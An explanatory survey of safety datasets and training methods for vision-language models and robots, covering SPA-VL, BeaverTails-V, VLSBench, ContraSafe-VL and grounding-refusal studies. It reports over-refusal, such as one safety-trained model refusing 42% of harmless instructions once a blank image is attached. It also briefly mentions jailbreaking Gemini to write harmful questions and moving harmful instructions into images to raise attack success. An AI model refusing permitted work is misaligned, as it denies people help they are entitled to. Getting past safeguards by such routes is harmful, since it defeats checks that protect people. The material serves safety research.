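HoliSafe, a test set for vision-language models, labels each prompt's image, its text and the combination of the two as safe or unsafe. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) lists the five types of prompt that result. The examples here are invented.

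| Image | Text | Together | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | A jam jar: "How do I get this open?" |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | A charity collection box: "How do I get this open?" |
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | A village shop: "What could I steal here unnoticed?" |
| Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | A half-finished forged raffle ticket: "How can I improve this?" |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | The same ticket: "Help me forge fifty more" |

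The list doesn't include unsafe images paired with harmless requests, such as a steward asking how to spot forged tickets. A dataset needs these prompts, or a model may learn to refuse whenever a picture looks suspicious.

Suppose a taxonomy has 20 hazard categories and three severity levels. A text-only dataset then has 60 cells to fill. Adding images raises that to 240, because four of the five types above are unsafe and each needs its own 60 cells. At 50 examples per cell, the dataset grows from 3,000 prompts to 12,000, or to 24,000 if every prompt also gets a harmless look-alike.

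Harm that arises only from combining an image with a question is the hardest to cover, because nobody can find it by checking images and questions separately. Suppose a developer has 100 harmless photographs and 100 harmless questions, and 20 of the 10,000 possible pairings are dangerous. A dataset that uses every photograph and every question once, paired at random, contains an average of 0.2 dangerous pairings. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) describes SIUO, a test set made up entirely of such cases. Its builders wrote some by hand and others with help from AI, and reviewed them all.

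### SPA-VL: three prompts for each image

*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a preference dataset with 93,258 training samples and 31,894 images. The dataset has six broad domains and 53 subcategories. The abstract reports 13 categories between those two levels, but the data table lists 15.

The team searched LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned web images, with six phrases for each subcategory. They discarded pictures containing more than five words and removed explicit material by hand. For each remaining image, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision wrote an easy question, usually starting with "what" or "how". Gemini 1.0 Pro then used captions and category names to turn it into a harder question and a statement. Because Gemini avoids writing harmful text, the team used a jailbreak for this step.

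Twelve models supplied the answers. For each prompt, the team drew two answers from models with different safety records. GPT-4V compared them twice, with the order swapped the second time, and the team dropped pairs that produced no clear choice. The table shows the four largest and four smallest categories, with the share of chosen answers in each that a safety classifier rated unsafe.

| Category | Training samples | Share of dataset | Chosen answers rated unsafe |
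|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud or deceptive action | 14,179 | 15.2% | 13.73% |
| Toxic content | 11,321 | 12.1% | 11.35% |
| Illegal activities | 11,025 | 11.8% | 13.83% |
| Unfair treatment | 10,684 | 11.5% | 7.15% |
| Persuasion and manipulation | 3,331 | 3.6% | 17.89% |
| Trade and compliance | 3,021 | 3.2% | 9.76% |
| Privacy | 1,907 | 2.0% | 12.11% |
| Defamation | 1,806 | 1.9% | 16.45% |

The largest category is about eight times the size of the smallest, which is fairly even for a safety dataset. The 15 categories score about 0.94 on the 0-to-1 entropy scale introduced earlier. None of them is specifically about weapons, self-harm or child abuse. Some of the 53 subcategories may cover these hazards, or they may be spread across "dangerous information" and "security threats".

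Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on increasing amounts of the data. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that the model still answered unsafely after DPO. AdvBench contains only text, while MM-SafetyBench and the team's HarmEval use images.

| Training samples | MM-SafetyBench | AdvBench | HarmEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.54% | 98.08% | 44.15% |
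| 1,000 | 18.75% | 91.54% | 26.04% |
| 5,000 | 4.46% | 10.00% | 1.89% |
| 10,000 | 2.53% | 5.77% | 0.38% |
| 30,000 | 0.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 90,000 | 1.49% | 0.00% | 0.75% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 5,000 samples, and going from 30,000 to 90,000 brought no further gain with DPO. Variety in the answers also mattered, because the safest models rarely give the kind of answer a model needs to learn to avoid. With about 10,000 samples, a model trained on answers from all twelve models failed on 0.58% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 32.50% for one trained only on answers from the three safest.

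These averages don't show that the model is safe in every subcategory, because HarmEval has only five questions for each of the 53. A model that passes all five could still fail on up to 45% of similar questions, at a 95% confidence level.

### BeaverTails-V and its severity labels

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the images in SPA-VL add too little. Qwen2-VL-7B answered unsafely 4.0% of the time when given only the text of SPA-VL's prompts, and 10.8% when given the images as well. For BeaverTails-V, the paper's own dataset, the rates were 3.6% and 27.6%. The difference between the datasets was much smaller on LLaVA-1.5, where adding images raised the rate by 21.6 percentage points for BeaverTails-V and 18.8 for SPA-VL.

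BeaverTails-V has 9 primary and 20 secondary categories. The team collected images with the Yandex search engine, using keywords that GPT-4 suggested and people refined. They put more effort into finding images at the more harmful levels. A small open model wrote eight prompts for each image, so the dataset's roughly 32,000 prompts may come from only about 4,000 images.

The team paired one random answer from the outputs of five models with the answer whose meaning differed most from it. This avoids pairs of near-identical answers, but two very different answers can be equally dangerous. The team also mixed in refusals from another model at a rate of 4%. Each pair has separate rankings for helpfulness and safety. Individual answers score from −3 (extremely harmful) to +3 (a refusal with a thorough explanation), and a bare refusal scores 0.

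BeaverTails-V also grades harm as minor, moderate or severe, the same levels as PKU-SafeRLHF. Ji, Chen and colleagues chart how these levels are distributed among the images in each category, and report that it has a smaller share of safe images than earlier datasets. In some SPA-VL categories, including unfair behaviour and risky finance, more than half the images are safe.

The severity of an image doesn't reliably indicate the severity of the request that comes with it. The published guide grades an oil spill as severe, but someone might share a picture of one to ask how to clean seabirds. A tidy laboratory bench would count as safe, even beside a question about making a nerve agent. The guide's categories also differ from the dataset's. The guide has no category for pornography, for example, and neither list has one for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

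### What the severity labels do in training

Safe RLHF-V applies Safe RLHF, with its separate reward and cost models, to prompts with images. The cost model learns from this loss, written here for one pair:

loss = −log σ(cost of more harmful answer − cost of less harmful answer) − k · [log σ(s₁ · cost₁) + log σ(s₂ · cost₂)]

The first part teaches the model to rank the two answers. The second uses a label s for each answer, which in the original Safe RLHF is +1 for harmful and −1 for safe. The constant k sets how much these labels count. Neither part uses the three severity levels, so when k is 1, a harmful answer with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the second part whether it helps someone cheat in an exam or plan a massacre.

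The method's formal constraint requires every answer to have a cost of zero or less. But training raises or lowers a penalty according to a moving average of costs, so, like Safe RLHF, the method limits only the average cost. It also caps the penalty, because training sometimes collapsed without a cap.

The cost model needed far more data than the reward model. With 5,000 training pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly and the cost model only 54.5%, barely better than chance. The cost model reached 76.6% with 10,000 pairs and 80.4% with 30,000. If the cost model learned so little from 5,000 pairs about all kinds of harm, it is unlikely to learn much about one rare hazard from a few dozen.

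GPT-4o compared LLaVA-1.5's answers to BeaverTails-V's test prompts before and after training. It preferred the version trained with Safe RLHF-V for helpfulness 77.0% of the time and for safety 57.9% of the time. A version trained by reinforcement learning on the safety rankings alone won 95.7% of the safety comparisons. Safe RLHF-V is therefore a compromise between helpfulness and safety, and a developer mainly worried about catastrophic answers might not want it. The paper doesn't break these results down by severity.

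The severity labels were more useful for training a guard model, Beaver-Guard-V. Compared with training only on safe and unsafe labels, training on severity labels raised accuracy from 78% to 85% and cut false alarms from 47% of safe items to 20%. But it also raised the share of unsafe items missed from 7% to 13%. The published scores don't separate the missed items by severity, so they don't show which guard is better for severe hazards.

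### Whether safety training on text is enough

If training a model to refuse dangerous text also taught it to refuse dangerous images, developers could skip most of this work. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does. On SafeBench, an existing image test, LLaVA-1.5 gave safe answers 50.61% of the time before safety training, 96.40% after training on text examples alone, and 96.60% after DPO with images.

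The VLSBench paper reports that questions in existing test sets often reveal the harm without the image. In four of these sets, including SafeBench, a safety classifier that saw only the text flagged nearly every prompt that it flagged with the image included. The paper introduces VLSBench, a set of 2,241 prompts whose questions are harmless by themselves. In one, the image shows drugs and syringes, and the question asks about getting fast results with "this equipment". Models trained only on text did worse on this test than models trained with images. Text-only training therefore seems to cover hazards that the words reveal, but not those that only the image reveals.

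Other evidence supports that conclusion. *Text2VLM* (2025) reports that models refused harmful prompts less often when part of the prompt was in an image, especially on medical topics. In *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026), three models received written safety guidance along with 100 harmful instructions. When the instructions moved from the text into the image, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 51.5% on one model, from 2.0% to 21.0% on another and from 25.3% to 39.2% on the third. The guidance was in the prompt, so this experiment is only indirect evidence about training.

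Even in datasets designed around combinations of image and text, the text alone can indicate whether a combination is safe. The audit *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (November 2026) examined HoliSafe prompts in which the image and text are each safe on their own. For seven of fourteen models, scores based on the request alone separated safe combinations from unsafe ones better than scores that also used the image. A developer could therefore cover every type of combination and still train a model that makes little use of the image.

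The most direct remedy is to keep the words fixed and change the picture. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, did this for 10,115 questions, each with one image that makes it safe and one that makes it unsafe. They edited some images to add a danger and others to remove one, so that traces of editing wouldn't reveal the label. Along with ordinary DPO, they trained on this loss:

loss = −log σ(score of an answer with its own image − score of the same answer with the other image)

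The score is the one DPO uses. Advice to run the lid under hot water should become more likely when the image shows the jam jar than when it shows the collection box.

The table compares preference datasets under the same training settings by the share of safe answers from Qwen2-VL-7B. Every model below the first row was first trained on ContraSafe-VL's example answers.

| Training | Average of eight tests | VLSBench |
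|---|---|---|
| None | 71.49% | 80.05% |
| Example answers only | 87.14% | 82.78% |
| Plus SPA-VL | 93.77% | 89.38% |
| Plus BeaverTails-V | 93.71% | 89.38% |
| Plus ContraSafe-VL | 96.89% | 96.52% |

SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V gave nearly identical results here, even though BeaverTails-V links image and text more closely. ContraSafe-VL's lead was largest on VLSBench, where the model has to use the image. But only ContraSafe-VL used the extra loss, so the gain may come from the method as much as from the data.

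BeaverTails-V's prompts are spread less evenly across categories than SPA-VL's. Violence accounts for 34% of its unsafe prompts, illegal acts or regulated goods for 25%, and privacy for only 2.4%. Matching each prompt with a safe counterpart improves coverage of combinations but doesn't add prompts about missing hazards.

Safety training with images can make a model more likely to refuse safe requests when any image is attached. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025), one model trained on image safety data refused 17.62% of safe instructions given as text alone and 42.15% of the same instructions with a blank white image attached.

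### Refusing to point

Some vision-language models answer by marking a place in an image, and a robot or program can act on the mark without a person reading it. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave five models 15,401 harmful requests twice, asking once for a text answer and once for a point or box. One request was for the object most likely to roll off a conveyor belt and injure somebody. On requests involving direct harm, the models refused 62.9% of the time when asked for text and 19.4% when asked to mark the image.

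The team fine-tuned two models on 120 to 300 refusals and several thousand harmless examples. The rate at which the models refused to mark the image then rose to at least 85% in each of 15 categories of direct harm. The smallest category seems to have had only about ten test prompts, so its rate is uncertain.

The test used 164 requests involving robot-safety hazards, a category left out of training. The table shows the share of these requests for which the models refused to mark a location. A "plain" refusal is ordinary text, while a "placeholder" refusal adds meaningless coordinates so that software that needs a location keeps working.

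| Model and training | Harm to people | Harm to the robot | Harm to property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before | 2.8% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, plain | 97.2% | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, placeholder | 100.0% | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| VisionReasoner-7B, before | 2.8% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| VisionReasoner-7B, plain | 100.0% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| VisionReasoner-7B, placeholder | 100.0% | 60.3% | 72.0% |

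The remaining failures mostly involve damage to robots and property, which is usually less serious than an injury. This is encouraging, but only about 36 of the test requests involved people.

How well refusal transferred depended on the topic of the training examples and the form of their answers. Qwen3-VL refused 82.9% of the robot-safety requests after training on direct harm alone, but only 25.6% after training on social stereotypes alone. Del Pinal and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained on harassment and tested on weapons. When the safety examples had only text answers, Qwen3-VL refused to mark the image in at most 3% of cases in any of the three areas tested. That version learned from only 20 refusals, which still raised its text refusals in two of the three areas.

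This is the closest test of a held-out image hazard among these studies, but the hazards are mostly everyday accidents. None of the studies holds out a rare, severe hazard, for example by removing all images of laboratory equipment from training and then testing on requests about pathogens. The results therefore don't show how a vision-language model would treat such a request if its training data had no examples of it.

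### Refusal demonstrations for robots

Robots that turn images and instructions directly into movements usually learn from recordings of completed tasks, which contain no refusals. It is expensive, and can be unsafe, to have a person steer a robot through dangerous tasks to record when it should stop. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) generate such demonstrations in simulation. The simulated robot starts the task, approaches the object, and returns to its resting position before it can do any damage.

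HazardArena has 51 risky scenarios in seven categories. Each has a safe twin that requires nearly the same movements, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot instead of a power socket. Comparing a robot's results on the two can distinguish refusing a risky task from lacking the skill to do it.

Chen and colleagues trained the robot model π0 twice, once on 1,000 safe demonstrations and once on those demonstrations plus 1,000 refusals. In simulation, both versions completed 36% of safe tasks, but adding refusals reduced the share of hazardous tasks completed from 33% to 4%. On a real robot arm, with harmless stand-ins for dangerous objects and a mannequin in place of a baby, hazardous completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4% across five tasks.

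These gains are large and the drawbacks small, but the refusals seem to cover the same hazards as the test. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in tasks where the safe and dangerous versions look alike, such as handing something to a baby. Refusals worked better for hazards that are easy to recognise, such as a power socket. Adding more demonstrations of obvious dangers may therefore do little to reduce failures on subtle ones.

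Chen and colleagues also tried a separate vision-language model that watches the robot and can stop it. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the property hazards, a category that includes throwing away a wallet or a ring. Its average catch rate over the seven categories was 77%.
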